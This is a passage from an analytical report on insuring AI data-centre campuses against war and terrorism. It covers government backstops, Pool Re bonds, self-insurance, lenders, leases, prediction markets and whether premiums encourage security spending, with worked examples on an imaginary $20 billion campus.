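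American insurers pay no premium for their federal backstop, which other businesses fund after an attack. Britain's Pool Re collects premiums before an attack and pays the government for its guarantee. The British system is therefore better at charging the people who benefit, although future policyholders would still have to repay a government loan after a very large loss.

Pool Re does not cover war, and its definition of terrorism may not fit attacks on data centres well. The law behind the scheme requires the attackers to be connected with an organisation that uses force to overthrow or influence a government. In its threat assessment, Pool Re expects any attack on a data centre to come from a lone individual or a small cell. An attack by a lone arsonist with no links to a group could lead to a dispute over cover, as could one by a group that wanted to stop an AI company and had no demands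 of the government.

Governments have offered cover for war itself mainly after a war has begun. In Ukraine, much of the public support comes from abroad, because its government has little money for a large guarantee. The World Bank's insurance arm and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) insure selected investments there. In 2024 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development announced a €110 million guarantee for reinsurers that cover war damage in Ukraine. Such sums can help a factory or a small hosting company, but €110 million is well under 1% of the value of the imaginary campus.

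In March 2026, the DFC launched a reinsurance facility of up to $20 billion in the Gulf, as Bolivar (2026) reports in *War-risk withdrawals and rate hikes pressure Gulf reinsurance market*. That limit equals the value of the whole imaginary campus, but the facility covers only ships and their cargo. The American government wanted to keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, and idle tankers disrupt that flow more directly than a damaged data centre does. Israel has a broader arrangement, in which a state fund financed from property taxes pays for direct war damage to buildings without requiring owners to buy a policy.

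### Should taxpayers stand behind AI campuses?

Correlated losses are the best reason for public cover. A private insurer must be able to pay soon after several campuses burn down, whereas a government can borrow the money and recover it over decades. In the earlier pricing example, holding capital for the whole $500 million layer made the premium ten times as high. A government guarantee for the worst losses could remove much of that extra cost, and the premium would still reflect the risk of attack.

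Governments also know more about attackers. Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, an American trade group, told Hemenway that insurers cannot get data on attempted attacks, for national security reasons. Governments also influence the danger, because they run the police and air defences and decide whether to go to war. Iran attacked Amazon's sites after American and Israeli forces had attacked Iran, and Amazon had no say in the decision to go to war. But governments could also share more of what they know with insurers, which would cost much less than a guarantee.

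The argument from public value is that banks, hospitals or the armed forces may need a site so badly that the country cannot wait for its owner to find the money to rebuild. This is persuasive for a cloud site that runs a payment system, but less so for a training campus owned by a company as rich as Amazon, which could rebuild without public help. Its main difficulty would be getting new chips, and insurance money would not make them arrive sooner. Smaller developers that borrow to build have a better case for public help, because without cover they may not get the loan.

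Evidence that public backing works comes largely from people who benefit from it. Aon told the Treasury that the American programme had cut the price of terrorism cover for property by about 80%. But the comparison starts in the panic after September 2001, and prices would have fallen anyway as years passed without another attack on that scale. Most insurers' groups that responded to the Treasury believe private capacity would shrink without the programme. They are probably right about the largest losses, but the need is less clear for smaller ones. Even when the DFC stepped in to help shipping in the Gulf, the Lloyd's Market Association pointed out that insurers were still selling cover, though at much higher prices.

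Critics object that the subsidy goes to companies that could afford to do without it. The Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill to reduce the federal deficit by more than $1 billion, presumably because the Treasury collects 140% of what it pays out. In theory this protects taxpayers, but it moves the cost to other businesses. After an attack on a technology company's campus, a bakery would pay a surcharge on its insurance, while the technology company's captive insurer might have borne only a fifth of the loss.

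A backstop can also make prices a weaker guide to danger. About 31% of American insurers include terrorism cover at no extra charge, so owners who get it free cannot tell from the price whether one site is more dangerous than another. Britain accepted the same drawback in 1941, but its factories and houses were already built. AI developers are still choosing where to build, so a flat price for public cover could lead them to put more campuses within range of an enemy.

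A government could keep most of the benefit by charging each owner in advance, charging more in more dangerous places, and covering only losses too large for private insurers. American legislators have shown little interest in this. Hermann describes an amendment in the House committee that would have cut the Treasury's share from 80% to 70%, raised the trigger to $250 million, and required a study of whether to charge insurers an annual fee. The large insurer in the example above would have received $350 million instead of $400 million. The committee rejected the amendment by 49 votes to 2.

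## Self-insurance, bonds, loans, contracts and betting markets

Insurers and governments leave most of the value of the largest sites uncovered, so somebody else bears that part of any loss. Patricia Kwan of the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings told Urosevic that insurance covers "only a third, maybe at best half" of a multibillion-dollar campus (*Data centre boom leaves hyperscalers self insuring billions, S&P says*). Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana reportedly has an even smaller share insured. Lederer and colleagues put its cover at $4 billion and its cost at $30 billion, and Meta now forecasts a cost above $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *The next big opportunity in data centers*. These figures are for insurance in general, not for war and terrorism cover.

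### Companies that insure themselves

A company can keep a risk by buying no policy and paying for damage from its own funds. It can also pay through a captive, an insurer it owns, which can buy reinsurance and, in the United States, claim on the federal backstop. If a captive pays $250 million to repair its parent's data centre and recovers nothing from reinsurers or the backstop, the parent's shareholders are still $250 million worse off.

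Suppose one company owns ten campuses like the imaginary $20 billion one. At the peacetime price of $3.2 million per campus, insuring the first $500 million of damage at each would cost $32 million a year, and the expected payout across all ten would be only $5.5 million a year. By keeping the risk, the company would save $26.5 million in an average year. One bad attack could cost it $500 million that insurers would have paid, or nearly 16 years of premiums, but a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual profit could afford the loss.

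A developer with one campus would save about $2.7 million a year but take on a one-in-500 annual chance of losing at least $250 million. If it had borrowed $16 billion of the $20 billion, a severe attack costing $3 billion would wipe out three quarters of its own stake. It would also have nowhere to move its customers during repairs. A company with many sites can often move customers to another site, which is one reason big cloud firms keep so much of their interruption risk. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* gives another reason: their downtime depends on connections between sites and is hard for an outsider to insure. Having many sites helps less if one attacker can hit several of them, as happened to Yandex.

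Outsiders learn very little about the danger from self-insurance, because they see no price. Amazon's Gulf losses were reportedly uninsured, and the company may have thought an attack unlikely, found war cover too expensive, or given the matter little thought. Cost does matter to some owners. Kwan describes investors taken aback by the premiums due before a site earns anything. Her colleague Charles-Marie Delpuech expects that a single very large loss could lead companies to insure risks they now keep.

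### Pool Re's terrorism bonds

A catastrophe bond passes the financial risk of a disaster from a sponsor, usually an insurer or reinsurer, to investors. A company set up for the purpose sells the bond and holds the investors' money in reserve. The sponsor pays the investors a regular return called a coupon. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, the sponsor takes some or all of the reserve. Otherwise the investors get their money back when the bond matures.

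Pool Re sold the first terrorism catastrophe bond in February 2019 (Insurance Journal, *U.K.’s Pool Re Sells Terrorism Risk Catastrophe Bond*, 2019). The three-year bond raised £75 million and paid a 5.9% coupon. It covered part of Pool Re's losses between £500 million and £700 million in a year, so a £600 million loss would have cost investors half their money. The bond matured without an attack on that scale in Britain, and Pool Re replaced it in March 2022 with a £100 million bond.

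The table's figures come from *Baltic PCC Limited (Series 2019)*, by the trade publication Artemis, and from Artemis's pages on the 2022 and 2026 bonds. Expected loss is the share of their money that investors can expect to lose per year on average, and the multiple is the coupon divided by that share.

| Bond | Size | Pool Re losses covered | Expected loss | Coupon | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
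| 2019 | £75 million | £500–700 million | 2.71% | 5.9% | 2.2 |
| 2022 | £100 million | £500–700 million | 2.38% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| 2026 | £100 million | £700 million–£1 billion | 2.52% | 5.5% | 2.2 |

Pool Re sold another £100 million bond in April 2025, at 5.9%. It is still running alongside the 2026 bond and covers the same range of losses.

Terrorism should be harder to price than hurricanes because attackers adapt and the record of large attacks is short. No outside modelling firm worked on the 2019 bond. Artemis suggested that this was because few terrorism models were available, although RMS had launched one in 2002 and modelled the 2026 bond. A major attack could also reduce the value of investors' shares and other bonds, which a Florida hurricane is less likely to do.

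Yet investors accepted a lower multiple than they usually get for natural disasters. The average for property catastrophe bonds was 2.97 in 2025, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best that Artemis reported. Bonds covering cyberattacks, another man-made danger, paid notably higher multiples. Pool Re's bonds are small and may appeal to investors who already hold plenty of hurricane risk, which could explain the low multiple. Investors may also have underestimated the danger. If the true expected loss in 2019 was 6%, the coupon was too low to cover it. Even then, the bond would have had a better than four-in-five chance of maturing without a loss, so its clean record doesn't show that the price was right.

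### Could a bond cover a data centre?

No catastrophe bond is known to cover attacks on data centres specifically. In March 2026, Insurance Insider ILS's *ILS market scopes potential for data centre risk transfer* reported that the first data-centre bond might appear within two years. The dangers under discussion were storms, floods, earthquakes, wildfires and cyberattacks. In October 2026, Artemis' *Data centre risk transfer news* described such bonds as still under discussion and design, mainly for earthquakes and hurricanes.

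Pool Re's bonds could still indirectly help pay for damage to a data centre. If terrorists attacked a British data centre and the insured damage cost Pool Re £850 million, investors in the two current bonds would lose half of their £200 million. They would lose nothing if a foreign missile caused the damage, because Pool Re does not cover war. The bonds' coupon reflects the risk of terrorism against commercial property across Britain, so nobody can work out from it the chance of an attack on one site.

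Unlike reinsurers, investors in a data-centre bond would have to put up the full amount at the start. For this reason Brad Adderley, a lawyer interviewed in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026), doubts that bond investors can carry more than part of the data-centre risk. On the imaginary campus, the $500 million layer has a rate on line of 0.64% in peacetime. Few investors would lock up $500 million for that when Pool Re pays 5.5%. Richard Pennay of Aon Securities thinks covering a portfolio of data centres is more efficient. A portfolio would spread the risk of a tornado or a lone arsonist, but it could concentrate the risk of war.

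The first data-centre bonds will probably have a parametric trigger, meaning they pay out when an instrument records an event of a given strength, such as ground shaking at the site. This avoids the need to value chips, which depreciate quickly. It could also avoid disputes about motive if investors agreed to pay for any explosion above a certain strength, whoever caused it, though few are likely to accept those terms for a site near a war.

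### What lenders ask for

Most developers borrow to build, and lenders usually require insurance because a burnt-out building is poor security for a loan. In a June 2026 report, summarised in Captive International's *Hyperscale data centres push beyond traditional insurance limits* (2026), S&P warns that the amount of cover could limit how much of a site's value lenders expect to recover if things go badly, and therefore how much they will lend.

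Suppose a bank has lent $12 billion against the imaginary campus, which has $8.5 billion of ordinary cover. If a fire destroyed everything, the insurance would fall $3.5 billion short of the loan. If a missile destroyed one building and the owner had no war cover, the other three would still be worth $15 billion, more than the loan. But the owner would have lost a quarter of its income and might struggle to pay the interest. The lender loses money only if the borrower cannot pay, so an attack that would make a small developer default could have no effect on a loan to Amazon.

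Lenders differ in how they treat gaps in cover. Lederer and colleagues explain that private credit funds, which often finance construction, accept more gaps in return for higher interest, higher fees and stricter conditions. Banks lend more cheaply, usually once a site has a steady income, but regulation leaves them less room to accept uninsured risks. In March 2026, investors including Blackstone reportedly turned down data-centre loans because the insurance was insufficient. Delpuech (2026) of S&P suggests in *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test* that lenders may come to favour assets that owners can credibly restore. That would count against a training campus full of chips that take a long time to replace.

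Interest rates are almost useless for estimating the chance of attack. Suppose the owner would default only after a severe attack, and the bank would then lose 30% of its $12 billion loan. If the annual chance of a successful attack is 0.2%, and one in ten successful attacks is severe, the bank's expected loss is 0.006% of the loan, or $720,000 a year. Even if the chance of a successful attack rose to 2% in wartime, the expected loss would be only 0.06% of the loan. By contrast, Volta, an AI cloud start-up building in Norway, had to pay 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate on a $5 billion loan in October. The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors* attributed this to a new, unrated borrower and a fall in technology shares, and did not mention attacks. A lender worried about attacks learns and achieves more by requiring war cover than by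 adding a few hundredths of a percentage point to the interest rate.

### Leases, uptime promises and force majeure

Technology companies rent many of their data centres, so the lease often determines who pays after an attack. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to Moody's figures in Fortune (2026). Landlord and tenant usually split the insurance, but under a "triple net" lease the tenant is responsible for insuring and repairing the whole site.

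Large tenants often negotiate the right to insure themselves. If a fire then destroys the tenant's share of the property, the landlord has no insurer to claim on and must rely on the tenant's promise to pay. According to Mondaq, landlords usually protect themselves by requiring the tenant to keep a minimum net worth or credit rating, and to buy ordinary insurance if it falls below that minimum. They may also demand annual audited accounts and a guarantee from the tenant's parent company.

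The landlord also promises, in a service level agreement, to keep power and cooling running nearly all the time, and gives the tenant a credit if it fails to. The credits can be far larger than the rent for the lost hours. Parametrix, which underwrites cover for such credits, gives the example of a 100-megawatt data centre with an annual rent of $144 million, where a 45-minute outage could cost the landlord $24 million, or two months' rent (Insurance Times, 2026). Parametrix's Sharon Haran says tenants may also gain the right to end the lease early, which he calls "a death penalty to the project". Many service level agreements apply whoever is at fault, so a landlord could owe the full credit after saboteurs cut the power, unless the contract makes an exception.

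Ordinary policies normally exclude penalties an owner agreed to by contract. Hamish Ravindran of Howden told The Business Times that in 18 months of searching he had found only three insurers that came close to a solution for outages.

An attack on a building site can be just as costly for the developer. 张 reports in *延期一天罚款500万美元，AI数据中心埋下新的债务风险* that new contracts penalise late delivery by more than $5 million a day. If arson like that at Meudon delayed a campus by two months, the developer could owe $300 million, perhaps more than the cost of the damage. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now builds AI data centres, bought 19 months of cover for a late opening and negotiated a lease that the tenant cannot cancel over certain delays. The cover was for a site in a hurricane-prone part of Texas, but the lease clause could also help after an attack if the delays it lists include those caused by attacks.

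Companies often try to escape such payments through force majeure, a clause that excuses them when an event beyond their control keeps them from doing what they promised. This may not work in the Gulf. The lawyer Mahmoud Abuwasel points to a dispute over a charter flight cancelled in 2015, when the war in Yemen closed Saudi airspace. Dubai's courts ruled in 2017 that the operator had promised a result, not just its best efforts, and that disruption was foreseeable because the parties had signed during a war. Abuwasel expects courts in the region to likewise make cloud providers refund customers, unless the contract clearly puts the risk of military disruption on the customer.

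The comparison is much stronger for cloud contracts signed since February 2026, because few customers or providers expected missiles before then. Even a full refund may cover only a small part of a customer's losses. A bank that pays $100,000 a month for cloud services and loses $2 million of business in a day would get back only its fees.

Nobody in this chain is likely to recover anything from the attacker. Abuwasel cites a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables that the US Navy cut during its war with Spain in 1898. The British company that owned them received no compensation, because the tribunal considered the cutting a legitimate act of war.

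### Betting on strikes

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a missile strike costs 20 cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 20%. The losing traders pay the winners, and neither side needs to own property that a strike could damage.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned such a market in 2003. Its Policy Analysis Market was to offer contracts on political, economic and military conditions in eight Middle Eastern countries. DARPA hoped trading would combine knowledge scattered among many people. The project's website also showed sample contracts on the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Trading had not started, so the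 project left no evidence about whether its prices would have been accurate.

Private companies have since built prediction markets like the one the Pentagon abandoned. On Polymarket, the best known, traders staked hundreds of millions of dollars on when the United States would strike Iran in early 2026. An insurer in Dubai could have used those prices to estimate the risk to data centres. If the market had put the chance of war in the next month at 30%, and the insurer thought that such a war would hit 1.3% of the region's data centres, the average site's chance of being hit would have been about 0.4%. Polymarket would have supplied only the 30%, but insurers find it hard to estimate the chance of war from past losses, and market prices can change by the minute as news arrives.

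Prediction markets are much worse at pricing rare events. Suppose a one-year contract on an attack at a Texas campus trades at 1 cent, and a trader is sure the true chance is 0.2%. The trader can bet against an attack by paying 99 cents for a contract that pays $1 if none occurs. The expected profit after a year is 0.8 cents, less than the 99 cents would earn in a savings account, so the trader has no reason to correct the price. An insurer relying on that price would overestimate the risk fivefold. Few people would trade such a contract, so one small order could move its price a long way.

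Insider trading can make a price more accurate, but it can also warn the target, and other traders may leave if they keep losing to insiders. In February 2026 Israeli prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian over Polymarket bets that allegedly used secret information about military operations. Bettors may also try to corrupt the record of what happened. In March 2026 gamblers threatened Emanuel Fabian, a reporter at *The Times of Israel*, because his account of a missile impact affected a Polymarket payout. A contract on whether Iran had "struck" Amazon's Bahrain site could have caused a similar dispute, since some sources describe a direct hit and others describe falling debris.

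The worst problem is that a trader could profit by causing the event. An arsonist who bought 100,000 contracts at 1 cent each would spend $1,000 and collect $100,000 after a successful attack. In a thin market, the arsonist would struggle to buy that many at that price. More trading would make the price more reliable, but it would also let the arsonist place a larger bet. Insurance law limits this danger by requiring buyers to have a stake in the property they insure, but Polymarket doesn't require its traders to have one. Britain's Parliament imposed the requirement on marine insurance in 1745, partly because people had been insuring ships and then sinking them.

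## Whether insurance pricing makes operators invest in security

A data-centre owner can reduce the risk from attacks by putting more distance between its buildings and the public, screening staff and visitors, detecting intruders sooner, or keeping spare computing capacity at another site. Insurers can give the owner reasons to take these measures.

The most direct incentive is a lower premium for a better-protected site. An insurer can also make security a condition of the policy, such as guards at all hours. Under English law, an owner who breaks such a condition can normally still claim if the breach could not have made that particular loss more likely. An owner who left the site unguarded could therefore claim for a missile strike, but perhaps not for arson.

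Some insurers inspect sites and advise on them. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to visit power plants, and adds surcharges to the premium based on what they find (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and so has an interest in showing that insurance improves safety. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Almost any policy on an AI campus would be that large.

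Insurers can also refuse to cover a site. Lenders usually require insurance, so a refusal can stop a project. But the owner learns little about what to improve unless the insurer explains its reasons.

Insurance could also influence where companies build. A researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that the 2026 attacks may make new projects in the Gulf harder to justify, and that countries as large as the United States and China have more room to build far from likely conflicts. But the price of insurance alone is a weak influence. The $500 million layer on the imaginary campus costs $3.2 million a year in a peaceful country and $25 million at the 5% rate quoted in the Gulf. If the campus used its full 400 megawatts all year, electricity that was one cent per kilowatt-hour cheaper would save it about $35 million, more than the difference in premiums. The shortage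 of war cover probably matters more, since a lender may turn down a campus that can insure only $100 million against war.

### A $50 million security plan

Suppose the campus faces a 2% annual chance of a successful attack, and the owner could halve that chance by spending $50 million on security. A successful attack would cost the layer's insurers $275 million on average, and the owner would bear another $250 million of damage.

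If the premium fully reflected the lower risk, it would fall by about $3.4 million a year, and the expected loss the owner bears would fall by $2.5 million a year. Over ten years, at an interest rate of 8%, these savings are worth about $40 million, so the owner would not spend the $50 million.

| Insurance | Owner's saving per year | Value over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.3 million | $35 million |
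| Same premium with or without the plan | $2.5 million | $17 million |
| 10% discount for the plan | $3.4 million | $23 million |
| Premium fully reflects the plan | $5.9 million | $40 million |

A 10% discount by itself is worth only about $6 million over the ten years. Even the full reduction may not last that long, because most policies run for a year, while the owner has to pay for the security at the start. If the owner could count on the lower price for only three years, the plan would be worth about $26 million.

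The decision is close, and other assumptions could reverse it. If the insurers' capital charge fell with the standard deviation of the payout, the plan would be worth about $55 million. Including the owner's lost income, which averaged $390 million per successful attack in the earlier interruption example, would raise the plan's value from $40 million to about $66 million. An owner that rents out its computers would then go ahead, but one that only trains models and has no sales to lose might not.

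Customers and other businesses also lose money when a site goes down, and neither the owner nor its property insurer pays for most of that. Suppose these outside losses equal the damage to the campus, $525 million on average. Halving the chance of attack would then save society $10.5 million a year, worth about $70 million over ten years, so society would gain from the $50 million plan that the owner turned down. A subsidy of a little over $10 million would persuade the owner to accept it.

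In a peaceful country the same plan looks much worse. If it cut the annual chance of an attack from 0.2% to 0.1%, the owner would save about $600,000 a year, worth $4 million over ten years. For the plan to be worthwhile even to society, outside losses would have to reach about $6.9 billion per attack, 13 times the average damage to the campus. Losses on that scale are conceivable at a cloud site that thousands of companies depend on, as in the Ashburn exercise, but much less so at a training campus.

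### When the insurer bears the loss

Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care because somebody else will pay. In the table, an uninsured owner would gain $35 million from the plan, while an owner whose premium never changed would gain only $17 million. Fixed-price insurance therefore cuts the owner's financial incentive to protect the site by about half.

A deductible restores some of the owner's incentive to invest in security. If the owner had to pay for the first $100 million of damage from each attack, the plan would be worth about $23 million to the owner even with a fixed premium, roughly as much as with a 10% discount and no deductible.

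Moral hazard may be weaker for attacks than for everyday losses. Trout cites experiments in which insured people became less careful about fairly likely losses, but the effect was smaller for very unlikely ones, perhaps because people had hardly been thinking about those anyway. Insurance also doesn't remove all of a frontier developer's reasons to protect a campus, such as the months it would lose to a competitor after an attack.

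Serious moral hazard is a reason to use deductibles and premiums that depend on security. It is also a reason against cheap public insurance, which could leave owners with even less incentive to protect themselves.

### A neighbour with poor security

An owner's security may be worth little if a neighbour has none. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening costs each airline 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, a loss of 1,000. Each airline also faces a 10% chance that a bomb in the other's unscreened luggage will be transferred to one of its planes.

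If the other airline screens, spending 185 on screening saves an airline an expected loss of 200. If the other does not, screening reduces its expected loss by only 180, because a transferred bag might destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore wants to screen only if the other does. They can end up with both screening and paying 185 each, or with neither screening and each expecting to lose 280.

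Companies that rent space in the same data centre can face a similar choice. Each can screen its own contractors, but a contractor its neighbour did not screen could start a fire that damages both companies' equipment.

Separate insurers do not solve this problem. Each airline's insurer covers that airline's losses even when another airline caused them, so if the other airline has no screening, the insurer can cut the premium by only 180 in return for screening. One insurer covering both airlines could require both to screen and reduce each premium by 200. A data-centre landlord could similarly require the same security standard in every lease.

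This dependence can make a small subsidy very effective. If a government paid one airline slightly more than 5 to screen, that airline would do so whatever the other did, and the other would then find screening worthwhile without help. Together they would be 190 better off, before counting the subsidy. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, worked out how to find the smallest group whose investment would lead everyone else to invest too.

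The problem is worse when one breach can spread to everybody. With ten airlines, screening is still worth about 181 to an airline when none of the others screens. But a virus can infect a whole computer network, so with the same probabilities, protecting one of ten unprotected computers is worth only about 77. Physical attacks on separate campuses do not spread like this, so the argument applies mainly to sites that share a building, contractors or a power supply.

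### Sending attackers somewhere else

Protecting one site can also put others in more danger. *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002) models attackers who divide limited resources among several targets. When one target visibly improves its security, the attackers shift effort from it to the others. Some may give up violence because it now achieves less, but in the basic model this effect is too small to offset the extra danger to the other targets.

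Suppose a second, identical campus also has a 2% annual chance of a successful attack. The first owner's plan cuts its own risk to 1%, but 60% of the attacks it avoids happen at the second campus instead, raising the risk there to 2.6%. Leaving aside losses to outsiders, the two campuses together save $2.1 million a year, worth about $14 million over ten years. The first owner still gains up to $40 million, much of it at the second owner's expense. A government subsidy for the plan would mostly pay to move attacks from the first campus to the second.

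An insurer of both campuses would take this into account. Its expected payout would fall by only $1.1 million a year, so it would offer a much smaller discount than an insurer of the first campus alone. A single insurer would therefore reward security more than separate insurers would where protection helps the neighbours, and less where it harms them.

Attackers cannot avoid hidden protection by choosing another target. Kunreuther and Heal compare LoJack, a tracking device concealed in cars, to a burglar alarm with a sign outside. The sign sends burglars next door, but thieves cannot tell which cars have LoJack, so every car in the area becomes riskier to steal. They cite Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt's finding that people who install LoJack receive less than a tenth of its total benefit to society.

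In Lakdawalla and Zanjani's model, one owner's hidden protection helps other owners only if attackers have an acceptable alternative to attacking. A campaign group might turn to lawful protest if it expected sabotage to fail, but a group committed only to violence would carry on as before.

For data centres, displacement is most likely with attackers who oppose AI in general, since they have hundreds of sites to choose from. A government trying to stop one developer's project has few other useful targets. Most of them belong to the same developer, so that developer has good reason to protect all its sites together.

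Lakdawalla and Zanjani use displacement to argue for subsidised insurance. If owners are protecting themselves at one another's expense, cheaper insurance may lead them to spend less on security. The effect depends on the form of the subsidy. If a government paid half of every premium, the security plan would save the owner only $1.7 million a year in premium, and the plan's value would fall from $40 million to about $28 million. A fixed payment of $3 million towards the premium would leave that value at $40 million.

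When attackers always choose the weakest target, every owner wants slightly better security than the rest, and spending can keep rising. Lakdawalla and Zanjani conclude that the government could then stop this through insurance only by giving every target full cover for free. That would be a poor policy for AI campuses, because free cover would remove a reason not to build near an enemy, and because police or air defences can protect many sites at once.

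### Pool Re's discount

Pool Re's discount for security is the nearest example in terrorism insurance. In 2018 Pool Re launched a free online questionnaire, the Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool, and let its member insurers take 5% off the premiums of businesses that had put effective measures in place, Insurance Journal reported. The discount rose to 7.5% in 2020, according to Insurance Journal (2020), and to 10% by the time Pool Re (2022) published a leaflet on the tool. Policyholders needed at least £50 million of declared property value to take part, according to youTalk-insurance's *Pool Re video introducing their Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool*. Almost any large data centre would meet that threshold.

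Pool Re has advertised the 10% discount as lasting three years. On the imaginary campus's peacetime premium of $3.2 million, that would save $320,000 a year, worth about $800,000 in total. The savings could pay for staff training or better procedures for checking visitors, but would cover less than 2% of the $50 million plan. The published discounts predate April 2025, when Pool Re changed its scheme, so its members may no longer offer the same terms.

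Because the tool relies on self-assessment, some businesses probably earned the discount for protection they already had. Terrorists attack too few British businesses for attack counts to reveal a modest improvement from the discount. A better test would compare security spending at businesses just above and just below the £50 million threshold.

### Guards against Somali pirates

Shipping has a much larger record of deliberate attacks. In 2008 the Joint War Committee added the Gulf of Aden to its list of dangerous waters, and many insurers charged less there for ships with armed guards. The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports of piracy, attributed 237 attacks to Somali pirates in 2011, 75 in 2012 and 15 in 2013. Pirates are not known to have hijacked any ship with armed guards during those years.

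The guards probably helped, but it is hard to say how much of the fall in piracy was due to them, and even harder to say how much was due to insurance. Foreign navies were also patrolling the area, crews were learning to make their ships harder to board, and Somali authorities were acting against pirates on land. Pirates could see which ships had guards and look for others, so the record of guarded ships partly reflects pirates choosing other targets, though fewer easy targets were left as more ships hired guards.

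Suppose the owner of a $50 million ship paid a war-risk premium of 0.1%, or $50,000, for a voyage, and a team of guards cost the same. A 50% discount on the premium would cover only half the cost of the guards. The owner would still have good reason to hire them, because pirates could hold a captured ship and its crew for months. As with the campus, the losses the owner expected to bear itself could matter more than the discount.

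Kidnapping insurance creates a further problem, because kidnappers may demand more from a victim they think is insured. Trout reports that a few specialist insurers have worked hard to limit this. The problem should not be a major concern for data centres, because most attackers want to do damage and gain nothing when the insurer pays.

Armed guards are also a poor comparison for protection against attack by a state. Stokel-Walker explains that a data-centre owner usually needs official permission to jam or shoot down a drone. Most of the industry's security standards focus on keeping intruders out. MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, doubts that physical protection is practical in a war zone. His company's spare capacity abroad would have earned little or no discount on a property policy, because it did not protect the building in Kyiv. An insurer covering the company's lost income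 would have valued that capacity much more.

### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have dealt with adaptive attackers for more than two decades, but *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that these insurers have done little to reduce their customers' risk. Most insurers assess security with long questionnaires, which often miss whether a company has set up its safeguards properly. They base most premiums on the customer's revenue or industry, so a company that spends more on security often pays no less for insurance.

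Better inspections would help, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and customers push for quick, undemanding assessments, and an insurer that insists on stricter ones may lose business. Insurers also struggle to learn from past attacks. The lawyers they hire to manage investigations sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were missing, in case the information is used against the customer in court.

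The case that cyber insurance has improved security rests largely on the conditions insurers attach to cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says insurers' worries in the 2010s made multi-factor authentication, a second check when a user logs in, a standard precaution. It gives no data separating insurers' influence from that of regulators or the attacks themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers now require multi-factor authentication, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. Their argument also draws on experience of the market and does not measure how insurance changed the number of attacks.

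Cyber insurers have nevertheless made money. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers' losses came to 32.4% of premiums, according to figures in Trout. Insurers' profits are not evidence that customers have a reason to improve their security, because an insurer can charge the right amount in total while charging careful and careless customers the same.

Theory also suggests limits to what better prices could do. Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2013), in *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks*, conclude from a mathematical model that cyber insurance does not correct underinvestment when one company's security depends on another's. They examine alternatives in which companies pool their losses or hire a shared security provider. Companies renting space in the same data centre could similarly share the cost of guards and a screening service.

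### Can insurers act as regulators?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as private regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they argue that insurers often know more than governments about what prevents losses, and that competition rewards insurers who find cheap ways to reduce them. Unlike a rule that applies to everyone, a discount also lets each customer decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Their examples include fire codes that insurers helped write, crash tests funded by car insurers, and discounts of about 20% for cars fitted with LoJack.

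Some of the better evidence that risk-based insurance pricing reduces losses comes from petrol stations. In a 2011 study that Trout cites, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White examined 14 years of leaks from underground fuel tanks. When one American state closed its public clean-up fund and station owners had to rely on private insurance priced by risk, costly leaks fell by more than 20%. Insurers could see a tank's age and design, and they knew from thousands of leaks how much each affected the risk.

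Nuclear power is a closer comparison for rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while an official American report had estimated once in 20,000. Trout notes that a later review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. Unlike a reactor, however, an attacker might study the inspectors and adapt.

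Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical. They argue that most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance itself encourages, and doesn't make customers safer than they would have been without insurance. The security plan illustrates their point. A 10% discount raises its value to the owner from $17 million to $23 million, but an uninsured owner would have valued it at $35 million. Only a premium that fully reflects the plan raises its value above that, to $40 million, and the extra $5 million comes from savings in the insurers' expenses.

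They also point out, in Trout's account, that an insurer may not keep the benefit of making a customer safer, because a rival can offer that customer a lower price the following year. Sharing large risks among insurers adds to this problem at a data centre. Suppose the lead insurer has 20% of a layer and spends $500,000 on a survey that cuts the layer's expected losses by $1 million a year. It saves only $200,000 a year, and the other insurers get the rest without paying for the survey.

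Abraham and Schwarcz have the better argument so far on attacks on data centres. Insurers lack the loss records that made fuel-tank pricing effective, and the known security discounts are small. Ben-Shahar and Logue's case is stronger for advice and minimum conditions than for pricing, because an insurer that has surveyed many sites may notice inexpensive improvements that an owner with one campus would miss.

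Market conditions also affect how much security insurers can demand. In a soft market like that of early 2026, an owner with several offers can turn down an insurer that asks for expensive security. In the Gulf, insurers have had more bargaining power since the war began, but they offer much less cover. At a 2% chance of attack, a premium cut that fully reflected the lower risk on a $100 million policy would save an owner considering the $50 million plan only about $8 million over ten years.

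### Proposals to require cover

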